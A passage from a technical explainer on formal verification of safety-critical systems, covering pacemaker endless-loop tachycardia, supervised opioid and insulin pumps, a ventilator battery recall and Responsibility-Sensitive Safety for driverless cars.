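Weakening a guarantee changes what the system is for, and the logic does not determine which guarantee to weaken. The pump could also have satisfied a specification in which it runs in methane whenever the water is high. That repair would also be sound under Georgescu and colleagues' theorem, which requires only that the new specification be achievable, fit what has happened and be no stricter than the old one. Someone who knows about mines would have to decide whether to risk flooding or an explosion, preferably before the pump is in use.

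The repair also takes time, and Georgescu and colleagues warn that it could become a bottleneck for large specifications. Pausing a mine pump may be acceptable, but a jet in flight cannot wait for a new shield. The checker also detects only events that the specification has variables for. The mine's variables are high water, methane and the pump, so the checker would miss a fire in the pump's motor until it affected one of them.

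## Pacemakers that follow their timing rules and drive the heart too fast

A pacemaker can drive a resting patient's heart at 120 beats a minute without breaking any of its rules, so a runtime monitor that checks for violations of those rules would not raise an alarm. This fault is called endless-loop tachycardia (tachycardia is an abnormally fast heart rate). It happens when the pacemaker responds to heart signals that its own pulses caused.

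### The timers

In a healthy heart, a patch of tissue in the right atrium, one of the two upper chambers, sets the rhythm by sending out an electrical signal. The signal makes the atria contract, pauses at the atrioventricular (AV) node while the lower chambers, the ventricles, fill with blood, and then makes the ventricles contract. Some patients need a pacemaker because the signal comes too slowly or does not reach the ventricles. A dual-chamber pacemaker has one wire in the right atrium and another in the right ventricle. It can use each wire to sense natural beats or to pace the heart, which means delivering pulses that cause beats.

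The manufacturer Boston Scientific released the specification of an older pacemaker as a challenge for researchers in formal methods. The challenge is hosted by SQRL, a software research laboratory at McMaster University in Canada, and described in SQRL's *Pacemaker Formal Methods Challenge*. Boston Scientific's *PACEMAKER System Specification* (2007) gives these rules and standard settings, with times in milliseconds (ms):

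| Timer | Standard setting | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate limit | 60 beats a minute (1,000 ms) | Pace if the heart would otherwise beat more slowly than this |
| Upper rate limit | 120 beats a minute (500 ms) | Never pace the ventricle sooner than this after its last beat |
| AV delay | 150 ms | After an atrial beat, wait this long, then pace the ventricle unless it has already beaten |
| Post-ventricular atrial refractory period (PVARP) | 250 ms | After a ventricular beat, ignore atrial signals for this long |
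| Ventricular refractory period | 320 ms | After a ventricular beat, ignore further ventricular signals for this long |

The pacemaker's timing rules let the heart rate rise during exercise. When a patient climbs stairs and the atria speed up, the pacemaker paces the ventricles once for each atrial beat, up to 120 times a minute.

### The loop, beat by beat

Electrical signals can also travel backwards through the heart, from the ventricles to the atria. After a normal beat, the backward signal usually meets tissue that is still recovering from the forward one, and stops there. But if a ventricle beats early, without an atrial beat before it, the way back may be clear. Suppose the backward trip takes 300 ms and the pacemaker has its standard settings:

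| Time (ms) | What happens | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ventricle beats early and the pacemaker senses it | The PVARP and the upper-rate timer start |
| 300 | The backward signal makes the atrium beat, and the pacemaker senses it | The PVARP ended at 250, so the AV delay starts |
| 450 | The AV delay ends | The upper-rate timer holds the pulse back until 500 |
| 500 | The pacemaker paces the ventricle | The PVARP and the upper-rate timer start again |
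| 800 | The paced beat has travelled backwards, and the pacemaker senses another atrial beat | The AV delay starts again |
| 1,000 | The pacemaker paces the ventricle | |

The cycle repeats every 500 ms, or 120 beats a minute. At rest, the heart's natural rhythm does not interrupt it, because the next natural beat would come later than the backward signal. A backward trip of 400 ms gives a cycle of 550 ms, or 109 beats a minute. If the trip takes less than 250 ms, the PVARP blocks the signal and no loop starts.

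### Why a proof about the pacemaker alone misses it

The loop could occur even if engineers had proved that the pacemaker's software follows every rule in the specification, because each step in the loop follows those rules. The rules specify how the pacemaker responds to an atrial signal, regardless of where the signal came from. Tests that play recorded heart signals into a pacemaker would also miss the loop. A recording does not change when the pacemaker delivers a pulse, so the pulse at 500 ms cannot produce the atrial beat at 800 ms.

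Jiang, Pajic and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, analysed the pacemaker and heart together. They wrote both as timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks attached. A clock can trigger a move to another state, and the move can reset the clock. The pacemaker model had five parts, roughly one for each timer. In the heart model, each chamber could beat at any time. The team used the model checker UPPAAL to check two properties:

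- Successive ventricular beats are never more than 1,000 ms apart.
- The pacemaker never paces the ventricle less than 400 ms after its last beat. (The team set the upper limit at 150 beats a minute.)

Both properties held, but neither rules out the loop, because the loop paces the heart at the upper limit and not above it. A stricter limit would not solve this, since the same rate is right for a patient climbing stairs. The fault is that the pacemaker keeps up this rate when the patient does not need it.

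The team then used UPPAAL to search directly for the loop, in which paced ventricular beats and sensed atrial beats alternate forever at the upper limit. They restricted the heart model to a healthy heart, whose chambers never beat that fast on their own. UPPAAL did not find the loop, because an atrial beat in the model could come only from the atrium's own timer or from a pulse to the atrium. When the team added a path that carried signals between the chambers in both directions, UPPAAL found it.

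A closed-loop analysis can also miss the fault if the heart model leaves out backward conduction. The team knew to include it because cardiologists had already described the loop. The result is therefore good evidence that model checking can reproduce a known fault, but weaker evidence that it would have found this one without that knowledge. *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing* (2016) also treats backward conduction as essential, but for modelling circuits within the heart tissue that cause abnormal rhythms.

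### From a simple heart to a detailed one

A heart model needs enough detail to distinguish one condition from another, but it also has to cover many different patients. In *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement* (2014), Jiang, Pajic and colleagues dealt with this by building a series of models:

| Model | What it contains |
|---|---|
| H0 | Many pieces of tissue, each passing the signal to its neighbours |
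| H1 | The atrium, AV node and ventricle, joined by two paths with delays |
| H2 | The same parts, with states merged where they respond to signals in the same way |
| H3 | The atrium and ventricle, joined by one path that may or may not carry a given signal |
| H4 | The atrium and ventricle, each able to beat at any time |

Each model allows everything that the one above it allows, and more. For example, H2 blocks a signal that reaches the AV node too soon after the last one, while H3 allows the signal to get through or not. Let P be the pacemaker, let ‖ mean "running together with", and let φ be a property that must hold in every run. Then:

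H4 ‖ P ⊨ φ ⇒ H3 ‖ P ⊨ φ ⇒ H2 ‖ P ⊨ φ

The same reasoning continues up to H0, which has too many parts to check directly. The team could therefore prove the two rate limits using H4, the easiest to check, and did so for all 8,000 combinations of pacemaker settings.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two properties also hold for the real heart, but this follows only if H0 covers everything a real heart can do. The lower limit also applies to pulses rather than contractions, so if a wire has slipped and its pulses no longer make the ventricle contract, the model still records a beat every second. Doctors have to check for this separately, and Boston Scientific's specification includes a test that weakens the pulses step by step until the heart stops responding.

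The implication does not work in reverse, because a property may fail with H4 due to something that only H4 allows. The team therefore checked each counterexample by hand against a more detailed model, which led to one of two problems.

Some counterexamples could not happen in a real heart. The team was studying a condition in which the atria beat very fast but the AV node lets through only some of the beats, such as one in three. This keeps the ventricles at a safe rate, but a pacemaker can undo this by pacing the ventricle after atrial beats that the node has blocked. When the team searched for this fault using H3, UPPAAL returned a run in which the heart's own path carried every atrial beat to the ventricle. In H2 the same run stopped at the second beat because the AV node had not recovered. A new search with H2 found a run in which the pacemaker caused the extra ventricular beats.

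Other counterexamples were possible but had more than one explanation. With H4, UPPAAL found a run that looked like the endless loop. In H3, the atrial beats could have come either from backward signals or from an atrium beating fast on its own. Doctors see both in real patients, but only the first is an endless loop. The team required the atrium's own beats in H3 to be at least as far apart as the upper limit allows, and the search then returned only the loop.

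These checks require people who understand both the heart and formal methods. *Automated Closed-Loop Model Checking of Implantable Pacemakers using Abstraction Trees* (2016) replaces part of the manual work with a tree of heart models. A program searches the tree for the most specific models that still produce the counterexample, and doctors then judge whether the counterexample is realistic. In *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Jiang extend the approach to other fields and give an example from cars.

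### How pacemakers end the loop

Boston Scientific's pacemakers look for three signs of an endless loop: the ventricles are beating at the upper limit, each paced ventricular beat leads to a sensed atrial beat, and the delay between the two stays nearly constant. If each delay is within 32 ms of the first for enough beats in a row, the pacemaker extends the PVARP to 500 ms for one beat. The 2012 paper gives the number of beats as 16 and the 2014 paper gives it as 8, which is eight or four seconds at 120 beats a minute. In the example above, the next backward signal would arrive after 300 ms, so the pacemaker would ignore it and the loop would end.

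Jiang and colleagues verified a simplified version of this countermeasure. UPPAAL could no longer find an endless loop, and both rate limits still held. But UPPAAL cannot store an earlier clock reading, so the simplified version checked whether each delay was between 150 and 200 ms, the range used in the heart model, instead of comparing it with the first delay. If the first delay is 150 ms and a later one is 190 ms, the simplified version counts both towards the eight it needs, while the real algorithm does not confirm a loop because the delays differ by 40 ms. The proof therefore does not show that the real algorithm would end every loop that the simplified version ends.

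The countermeasure can also make the ventricles miss a beat. Suppose a patient whose AV node blocks all signals is exercising, and the atria are naturally beating 120 times a minute. The pacemaker paces the ventricle 150 ms after each atrial beat, so the next atrial beat always comes 350 ms after a pulse. All three signs of a loop are present. If the pacemaker extends the PVARP, it ignores a natural atrial beat, and the ventricles go one second between beats. The verified properties allow this because a one-second gap is within the lower limit.

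A permanently longer PVARP would prevent many loops from starting, but it would limit exercise. With a PVARP of 400 ms, the pacemaker ignores any atrial beat that comes less than 150 + 400 = 550 ms after the last one it followed. If this patient's atria reach 111 beats a minute during a climb, their beats are 540 ms apart, so the pacemaker ignores the next one and falls back to pacing at 60, which cuts the patient's heart rate almost in half.

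Boston Scientific's specification includes a more limited option that extends the PVARP only after an early ventricular beat. An extension of 100 ms would have prevented the loop in the example, but the option is off by default. The specification also warns that two of the pacemaker's modes may be unsuitable for patients whose slow backward conduction causes loops that doctors cannot prevent by changing the settings.

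### A countermeasure that failed its check

Pacemakers have a separate countermeasure for fast atrial rhythms. After counting enough atrial beats less than 350 ms apart, the pacemaker switches to a mode in which it paces the ventricles without following the atria. When Jiang and colleagues added this to their model, they found two faults.

The first was that the pacemaker might never switch. It cannot detect atrial signals for a short time after each ventricular beat. If the atria beat every 200 ms and one beat falls in this period, the pacemaker measures one gap of 400 ms instead of two of 200 ms, and counts it as slow. If this happens often enough, the count never gets high enough to trigger the switch.

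The second fault violated the lower rate limit, which had held before the team added the countermeasure. When the pacemaker switches back to its normal mode, an atrial beat can restart the wait for the next ventricular pulse. For example, if the atrial beat comes 990 ms after the last ventricular beat, the pulse comes at 1,140 ms instead of 1,000 ms.

Unlike the endless loop, these faults surprised the researchers, which makes them better evidence that closed-loop verification can discover problems. However, they were found in a model built from published descriptions, and the real pacemakers may not share them. The researchers could test a real pacemaker with an electronic heart simulator, but they lacked the detailed software information needed to refine the pacemaker model.

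### Verified code and newer heart models

A proof about a model also doesn't cover the code that runs on the device. In *From Verification to Implementation*, Pajic, Jiang and colleagues presented a tool that translates a verified UPPAAL model into a form from which standard software can generate code. They used a pacemaker as their example and tested the result on hardware. Automatic translation removes one source of human error, but the generated code would still follow the model's timing rules, including the ones that permit the loop.

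In *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device), Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose formal verification for the software in artificial organs. They argue that it closes the gap left by testing, which finds only the failures somebody thought of. This is too optimistic if the specification covers only the device, because pacemaker code that follows Boston Scientific's timing rules can still drive the heart too fast in an endless loop.

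Other recent work improves the heart models. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses model checking to check four properties of a 33-node heart model, including that the ventricles activate 180 to 240 ms after the atria. The method samples the heart's signals every millisecond and assumes that they do not change between samples. Such checks give engineers more reason to trust a heart model before they use it to test a pacemaker. But none of the four properties concerns backward conduction, so a heart model could pass all of them and still be unable to produce the endless loop.

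*SimICD* (2025) connects a virtual implanted defibrillator, based on Boston Scientific's manuals, to a varied group of virtual patients. The defibrillator detects and treats dangerous rhythms, and the simulated heart responds. These hearts are far more detailed than Jiang and colleagues' models, but *SimICD* is a simulation and offers no proof.

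## Infusion pumps for pain relief and insulin

A drug keeps affecting the patient after the pump has stopped, so the pump's controller has to act before the patient is in danger. A proof that it acts early enough depends on how quickly the patient's body responds. Researchers have analysed opioid and insulin pumps together with models of the patient.

### A supervisor for a pain-relief pump

Patients in hospital can often give themselves opioids by pressing a button on a pump. Too much of the drug slows their breathing and can kill them. Mangharam and Pappas note in their slides on medical devices, *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, that overdoses still happen despite the pumps' safeguards. Staff cannot watch every patient continuously, and people start to ignore alarms because so many are irrelevant.

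*Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems* (Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues, 2012) analyses a system that stops the pump without waiting for a nurse. A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, measures the patient's heart rate and blood oxygen level and sends the readings over a network to a program called the supervisor. If the readings suggest an overdose, the supervisor sends the pump a command to stop. Otherwise the pump keeps delivering at its programmed rate.

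The patient model calculates how the drug spreads between blood and tissue and how it affects the oximeter's readings. The patient's condition can be safe, alarming or critical, and the safety property is that it never becomes critical. The shortest time a patient can spend in the alarming condition before becoming critical is t_crit. The property holds if the time between the patient entering the alarming condition and responding to the pump stopping is at most t_crit.

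Mangharam and Pappas's slides give these worst-case delays:

| Source of delay | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Oximeter | 1 |
| Network | 0.5 |
| Supervisor | 0.2 |
| Pump's processing | 0.1 |
| Pump coming to a stop | 2 |
| Patient's response to the drug | 10 |
| Total | 13.8 |

The slides give no value for t_crit, but they do give a formula for a simple patient whose oxygen level falls along an exponential curve:

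t_crit = (1/α) × ln((H₁ − C)/(H₂ − C))

Here H₁ and H₂ are the oxygen levels at which the alarming and critical regions begin, C is the level towards which the drug is driving the patient, and α measures how fast the patient gets there. Suppose H₁ is 90%, H₂ is 80%, C is 70% and α is 0.02 per second. Then t_crit is ln(20/10)/0.02, or about 35 seconds, which leaves plenty of time. If the patient deteriorates three times as fast, t_crit is under 12 seconds and the pump stops too late.

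The largest delay is the patient's, which engineers cannot shorten. If the drug already in the blood kept deepening its effect for five minutes, a supervisor that waited until the patient entered the alarming region could not save either of these patients, so it would have to predict the danger. A 2012 version of the slides leaves out the patient's 10 seconds, so its delays total only 3.8 seconds, and the patient with 12 seconds to spare would pass that check. Leaving out the 10 seconds is justified only if the estimate of t_crit already allows for the drug's continuing effect.

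### What the team checked

The team used the model checker UPPAAL, as in the pacemaker work. UPPAAL handles clocks well but cannot follow a curve like the one above, so the team built a detailed patient model in the simulation software Matlab and used it to set the times in a simpler UPPAAL model. Pajic and colleagues then verified three properties:

- The patient never enters the critical region.
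- If the patient enters the alarming region, the pump stops.
- If the oxygen level falls below a further threshold, it eventually rises above it again.

These results carry over to the detailed model only if the simple patient can deteriorate at least as fast as the detailed one. Pajic and colleagues show that the relationship between their two models preserves this timing. They can calculate t_crit exactly for a patient with fixed characteristics, and can calculate a bound when the characteristics vary within known ranges. For more complicated patients, the slides propose estimating t_crit by simulation. The model checking would still be exhaustive, but it would depend on a value obtained by testing, so a patient who deteriorates faster than any simulated one could still be harmed.

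Like the tank whose inlet never opens, a pump that never delivered any opioid would satisfy all three properties.

The proof also assumes that the oximeter reads correctly, that messages arrive within half a second and that the pump responds to commands. *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, by other researchers, addresses the last assumption. It describes how they translated the US Food and Drug Administration's generic model of a pain-relief pump into UPPAAL and checked it against the agency's generic safety requirements. This check gives some reason to believe that a pump built to this model will stop when commanded to, provided the message arrives.

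### When the stop command gets lost

If the network loses the stop command, the pump keeps delivering the drug to the patient, even though the supervisor correctly issued the command and the pump is following the last instruction it received.

The remedy is to replace the stop command with a permission that expires. The supervisor repeatedly allows the pump to run for a limited time, and the pump stops by itself unless it receives a new permission. If the network fails, the pump therefore stops delivering the drug when its last permission expires.

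The engineers still have to decide how long a permission can safely last. In the worst case, the supervisor grants one just before the patient enters the alarming region, and then the network fails. The pump runs for the whole permitted time on top of the 13.8 seconds of other delays, so for the patient with a t_crit of 35 seconds, a permission can last at most about 21 seconds. A shorter one is safer but interrupts pain relief more often. If the supervisor renews permission every 5 seconds, a pump with a 20-second permission keeps running when two messages in a row are lost, while one with a 6-second permission stops after a single loss.

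The new design has its own assumptions. The pump's clock has to work, and the pump has to reject old permissions. Otherwise, a message delayed by a minute could restart the pump after the supervisor has decided to stop it.

In a related design, the supervisor sends the pump a list of commands, such as the normal rate for this round, a lower rate for the next and then a safe mode. If no new list arrives, the pump follows the remaining commands in the old one. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* points out that this design relies on the strong assumption that the supervisor is trustworthy. A faulty supervisor could keep renewing the pump's permission to infuse while the patient stopped breathing.

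An earlier study, *Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems*, shows why engineers need to include failures in the analysis. A simple controller from the literature did not guarantee the patient's safety under certain failures, and the study describes a more complex controller that does.

### Insulin has no safe "off"

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body to control their blood sugar (glucose). In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a control algorithm uses the readings to set the rate of an insulin pump. Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, give the main glucose limits in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). Below 70, a patient risks seizures, unconsciousness and, in extreme cases, death. A level above 180 is too high, and one that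 stays above 300 can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition.

Stopping an insulin pump does not remove the insulin it has already delivered. Insulin's effect peaks about two hours after delivery and can last up to seven hours. So a dose that was right for a patient's glucose at ten o'clock may be wrong at midnight, when its effect is greatest.

Mangharam and Pappas point out that a glucose controller has no simple fail-safe mode. With the opioid pump, only an overdose endangers the patient, so the supervisor can stop the pump whenever it cannot confirm that the infusion is safe. But if an insulin pump stops for too long, the patient's glucose rises. An expiring permission would protect the patient from too much insulin but could cause harm by leaving them with too little.

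### A pancreas without a patient

Some proofs about insulin systems leave out the patient. In *Translating SysML Activity Diagrams for nuXmv Verification of an Autonomous Pancreas*, Staskal, Simac and colleagues checked the design of a system that delivers insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. They translated its design diagrams into 12 modules for the model checker nuXmv, covering tasks such as refilling insulin, replacing the sensor and connecting to a fitness app. Together the modules can reach 10,977 states.

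All 29 safety requirements held. According to Staskal and colleagues, six of them check that the system properly administers medication while operating. But none of the 12 modules represents the patient's body, so the requirements cannot show that a dose keeps glucose within safe limits.

Staskal and colleagues did find problems in the design. In one run, the system developed a fault, went into maintenance and then returned to operation with the fault still present. This was possible because the diagrams did not specify which task should come first. The researchers added an assumption that maintenance is complete and the fault resolved before the system resumes operation. This made the model behave sensibly, but a real device needs software that enforces the assumption. They also found that the diagrams were inconsistent about what should happen after a self-test. One returned the system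 to operation, while others allowed it to stay in maintenance.

### Twelve hours after dinner

Chen and colleagues' 2017 proof includes both the controller and the patient. The controller has five insulin rates, or "basal" levels, and chooses among them according to the sensor reading:

| Sensor reading (mg/dl) | Lower set of rates | Higher set of rates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 to 115 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
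| 120 to 175 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 180 to 295 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 300 or more | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The controller keeps its previous rate when a reading falls in a gap between bands, so a reading that fluctuates around 120 does not keep switching the pump between rates. Chen and colleagues designed this controller to test verification tools and do not propose it for clinical use.

The Dalla Man model, a set of equations describing how insulin and glucose move through the body, represents the patient. The FDA has accepted a simulator based on this model as a substitute for animal trials of certain controllers. The simulated patient starts with a glucose level between 120 and 160 mg/dl, eats a meal containing 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate, and then eats nothing for 12 hours. The sensor can be wrong by up to 10 mg/dl in either direction, in any pattern. The controller acts every 5 minutes, or 144 times overnight.

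The program, called Flow*, computes a reachable set for the whole night. At each step it works out which rates the controller might choose. For example, if glucose could be anywhere from 105 to 112, the reading could be anywhere from 95 to 122, so the controller might use either the second or the third rate. The program splits the set and follows both possibilities. If it did this at every step, it would end up with 2¹⁴⁴ pieces, so it merges pieces that belong to the same moment into one larger set. Each run took four to five minutes. The results with sensor errors were:

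| Property | Lower rates | Higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose never falls below 70 | Proved | Proved |
| Glucose never rises above 300 | Not proved | Proved |
| Glucose is between 70 and 180 in the last two hours | Not met | Not met |

With the lower rates, the computed set extended above 300 but no simulation did, so that result is inconclusive. Chen and colleagues left the search for rates that satisfy all three properties to future work.

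The proof covers a simplified model of the patient. Flow* had difficulty with the original equations for digestion, so Chen and colleagues replaced them with fitted curves. They describe the difference as tiny, but their stated tolerance is about 0.03 per gram of carbohydrate, and the fitted curve peaks at only about 0.1 per gram. To extend the guarantee to the original equations, they would have had to prove a limit on this error and include it in the calculation. They decided against this because the original equations only approximate laboratory measurements. That is a sensible choice for testing a method, but it leaves unknown how the error affects the guarantee for a real patient.

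### Other patients and other nights

Flow* covered every permitted meal size, starting level and sensor error, but only one set of values for the patient's body. Real patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin. Mangharam and Pappas describe a test of five sets of hospital guidelines for giving insulin in intensive care. The researchers programmed the guidelines as controllers and tried them on 30 simulated patients. Some patients had dangerously low glucose or large swings in glucose. The guidelines did not adapt to people who were unusually sensitive or resistant to insulin.

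The slides suggest grouping patients by their sensitivity to insulin, proving safety for each group, and then finding out which group a new patient belongs to. The last step is risky because engineers cannot safely test a patient's response with an extreme dose, whereas they can test a car's handling with a sharp turn.

The Dalla Man model, as Chen and colleagues used it, also leaves out physical activity, prolonged fasting and the hormones the body releases when glucose is low. Omitting those hormones probably makes the proof more conservative about low glucose, because they would help to raise it, but omitting exercise makes it less conservative. If a patient at 100 mg/dl goes for a run and glucose falls by 1 mg/dl a minute, the controller turns the pump off at 75, after 25 minutes. Five minutes later the patient is at 70, and insulin from the past two hours has not yet reached its full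 effect.

The model also assumes that all the insulin the pump delivers enters the tissue under the skin. If the tube comes loose, none of it does. Glucose rises, and the controller correctly moves to higher rates, but this has no effect. An illness that makes the body less responsive to insulin would produce similar sensor readings, although the patient would then need more insulin, not a new tube. A monitor could compare the measured glucose with the model's prediction, but because insulin acts slowly, it might take hours to confirm that something was wrong, and glucose readings alone would not show which problem had occurred.

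### Searching for bad nights

Falsification is a less demanding alternative to proof. A program runs many simulations in search of one that violates a property, guided by how close earlier runs came to a violation. If the property is that glucose stays above 70, a run whose lowest level is 85 has a margin of 15, and one that falls to 66 has a margin of −4. The program changes the meals or sensor errors to reduce the margin until it finds a violation or runs out of time. It can use a detailed simulator and the controller's real software, but failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists.

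Chen and colleagues describe two such studies by Sankaranarayanan and other researchers. In the first, the researchers tested a controller that they had reconstructed from published descriptions. They checked about six properties and found violations of three. They could not find violations of the others, which concerned long periods of low or high glucose.

The second study tested the complete, unmodified software of a controller that turns the pump off when it predicts low glucose. Patients had already used this controller in clinical trials outside hospital. The search found patterns of sensor error that made the software forecast glucose wrongly and fail to stop or restart the pump when it should have. It found no case in which the controller commanded excess insulin while glucose was already low.

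These failures show that passing a trial does not rule out dangerous combinations of inputs. However, the search could choose the most harmful sensor errors, while real errors follow their own patterns, so the researchers concluded that they needed to repeat the tests with more realistic errors. The 2017 proof covers every pattern of errors within 10 mg/dl, so within that limit it does not depend on which patterns are realistic.

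### A sensor that is 50 too high or too low

Sensor errors can be much larger than 10 mg/dl. Chen and colleagues mention poor calibration, lost signals and pressure on the sensor, which can lower the reading when a patient lies on it. The table below applies the higher set of rates to a sensor that is wrong by a constant 50 mg/dl:

| True glucose (mg/dl) | Rate with a correct sensor | Rate if the sensor reads 50 too high | Rate if it reads 50 too low |
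|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 250 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Every rate in the table is correct for the reading, and none exceeds the controller's maximum. A check of the software against its dosing rule would find no fault. But because the sensor reads high, the pump continues to give insulin to a patient at 60 mg/dl, who needs it to stop. The pump does not turn off until the reading falls to 75, when the true level is 25.

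An equal error in the other direction does less harm. The pump turns off too early, but it restarts when the reading reaches 80, at a true level of 130. The controller still reacts to changes in glucose but keeps the patient about 50 mg/dl too high. A sensor stuck at 60 is much more dangerous, because the pump never restarts and glucose can rise past 300 while the display shows that it is too low. A patient who trusts the display may eat sugar and raise it further.

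Chen and colleagues do not expect any algorithm to work well with large sensor errors, because it faces the same problem as the monitor with the faulty float. Extra information can help, such as a finger-prick test or a rule that rejects physically impossible jumps in the readings. But the rule would miss a sensor that drifts gradually to 50 too high, so someone has to do the finger-prick test.

### A ventilator battery in a cold room

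In July 2015 the FDA classified a recall of two Dräger ventilator models as Class I, its most serious type. The batteries in an optional power supply ran out much earlier than expected while the indicator still showed enough charge, and the power-failure alarm did not sound. The ventilators could therefore stop without warning, which can leave a patient without oxygen.

Fu and colleagues explain the fault as an unstated assumption about temperature. In their account, the controller estimates how much time the battery has left and triggers an alarm when the estimate is between 30 and 35 minutes. The estimate assumes that the battery's capacity is constant, which is reasonable at normal room temperature. For a battery with a capacity of 1 between 15 and 35°C, they give the capacity at temperatures from −10°C up to 15°C as:

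capacity = 1 − 2 × (25 − T)/100

Suppose a full battery normally lasts two hours, and a proof shows that the alarm always sounds when the controller's estimate of the remaining time reaches 35 minutes. At 10°C the battery has 70% of its normal capacity, so it lasts 84 minutes. When it runs out, the controller still estimates that 120 − 84 = 36 minutes remain, so the alarm has not sounded. The proof is correct, but the patient gets no warning before the battery runs out.

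The temperature explanation is plausible but not certain. Few hospital rooms get as cold as 10°C, and an old battery that had lost 30% of its capacity would cause the same failure in a warm room. In both cases, the controller uses a fixed value for battery capacity that is no longer accurate. Fu and colleagues discuss a second recall from 2015, in which static electricity could stop a heart pump by corrupting data in its motor controller. They attribute this to an unstated assumption about humidity, since static builds up more easily in dry air.

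They propose writing down how each part of the system depends on its surroundings and adding this to the model. For the battery, an engineer lists ranges of temperature and humidity with the capacity in each. A program turns the list into a diagram that doctors can read and combines it with the model of the ventilator. A model checker can then look for failures at different temperatures, but only if someone thought to list temperature. The lists can also have gaps. In their example, one entry covers humidity from 10 to 30% and another from 40 to 60%, so neither applies at 35%.

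### How far conditions can change before a property fails

Engineers can also work backwards from the property to find how much conditions can change before it fails. The two-hour battery's alarm sounds only if the battery lasts at least 85 minutes, because that is when the controller's estimate falls to 35. The capacity must therefore be at least 85/120, or about 0.71. By Fu and colleagues' formula, the room must then be no colder than about 10.4°C. A hospital can check that limit more easily than a general assumption that the room is at a normal temperature.

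The temperature limit depends on the property. At 12°C the battery lasts about 89 minutes, so the alarm sounds, but only about 4 minutes before the power fails. If staff need 30 minutes to respond, the battery has to last 115 minutes. In the formula, the capacity drops to 0.8 as soon as the temperature falls below 15°C, which gives only 96 minutes, so the stronger property does not hold below 15°C.

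The same calculation works for the pain-relief pump. With the oxygen levels in the earlier example, the condition holds as long as ln(2)/α is at least 13.8 seconds, so α can be at most about 0.05 per second. The patient can deteriorate up to two and a half times as fast as in the first example before the guarantee fails. If the network's delay grows from half a second to 10 seconds, the total delay rises from 13.8 to 23.3 seconds, and that limit falls to about one and a half times.

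For more complicated systems, software has to search for these limits. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sanjian Chen and others of a controller that regulates glucose during surgery. The earlier study used an automated solver to find ranges of patient characteristics and controller settings for which the system is provably safe. Doctors could in principle compare a patient with those ranges, but the study did not include meals or sensor errors.

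Limits calculated for one condition at a time can be misleading when several conditions change together. In Fu and colleagues' example, dry air reduces the battery's capacity to 0.9, and cold at 11°C reduces it to 0.72. The alarm still sounds under either condition alone. When both apply, their method uses the worse value, 0.72, and predicts that the alarm will sound about a minute before the power fails. But if dry air removes a tenth of the capacity left by the cold, capacity falls to about 0.65. The battery then lasts only 78 minutes, and the ventilator stops without an alarm.

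## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a proof that a car will not be to blame

The proofs about pumps assume limits on how a patient's body responds to a drug. A proof about a driverless car also has to assume limits on what other drivers do, and other drivers make mistakes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore gives each car a set of duties, with a proof that no collision happens if everyone meets them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced RSS at Mobileye, a driving-technology company owned by Intel, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

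"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" starts with a car on a busy motorway, with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If they swerve into it, it can do nothing to prevent a collision, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. The paper therefore rejects absolute safety as a goal. Instead, it formalises one interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. The interpretation should match how people understand the law and should let the car drive normally. It should also be possible to check, so that an action that looks harmless now cannot later lead to an accident that is the car's fault.

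### Five rules and a proper response

RSS starts from five rules that most drivers would recognise:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. When the gap is smaller than this, the situation is "dangerous" and the rear car must make a *proper response*. During a short response time, it may do anything except accelerate faster than a set rate. After that, it must brake at or above a set rate until the gap is safe again, and if it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must not start moving again. The front car must not brake harder than a set maximum.

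Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also sets a minimum sideways distance. It treats a situation as dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too small, because two cars can't collide otherwise. The required response depends on which distance became too small last. A car that closes in on another in its lane has to brake, while cars that drift towards each other have to stop drifting.

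At junctions, one route has priority. Under the third rule, though, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. The fifth rule applies when someone else fails to respond properly. If a neighbouring car keeps drifting across, a car must brake or move over if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else.

### What the induction proves

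The proof covers two cars at a time and divides their journey into stages, each beginning in a situation that isn't dangerous. No collision can happen while the situation stays that way, because cars have to get too close before they can touch. If it becomes dangerous and the cars respond properly, the definition of the safe distance guarantees that they won't collide before they either return to a safe distance or stop. In both cases a new stage begins, and the argument repeats.

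This works for a whole road only if a car's duties never conflict. In RSS, a car works out its response to each neighbour separately and then obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that just one more duty could create a conflict. If a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

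Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users respond properly, there are no collisions, a result they call "utopia". They also prove that a car that responds properly never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than the assumed maximum.

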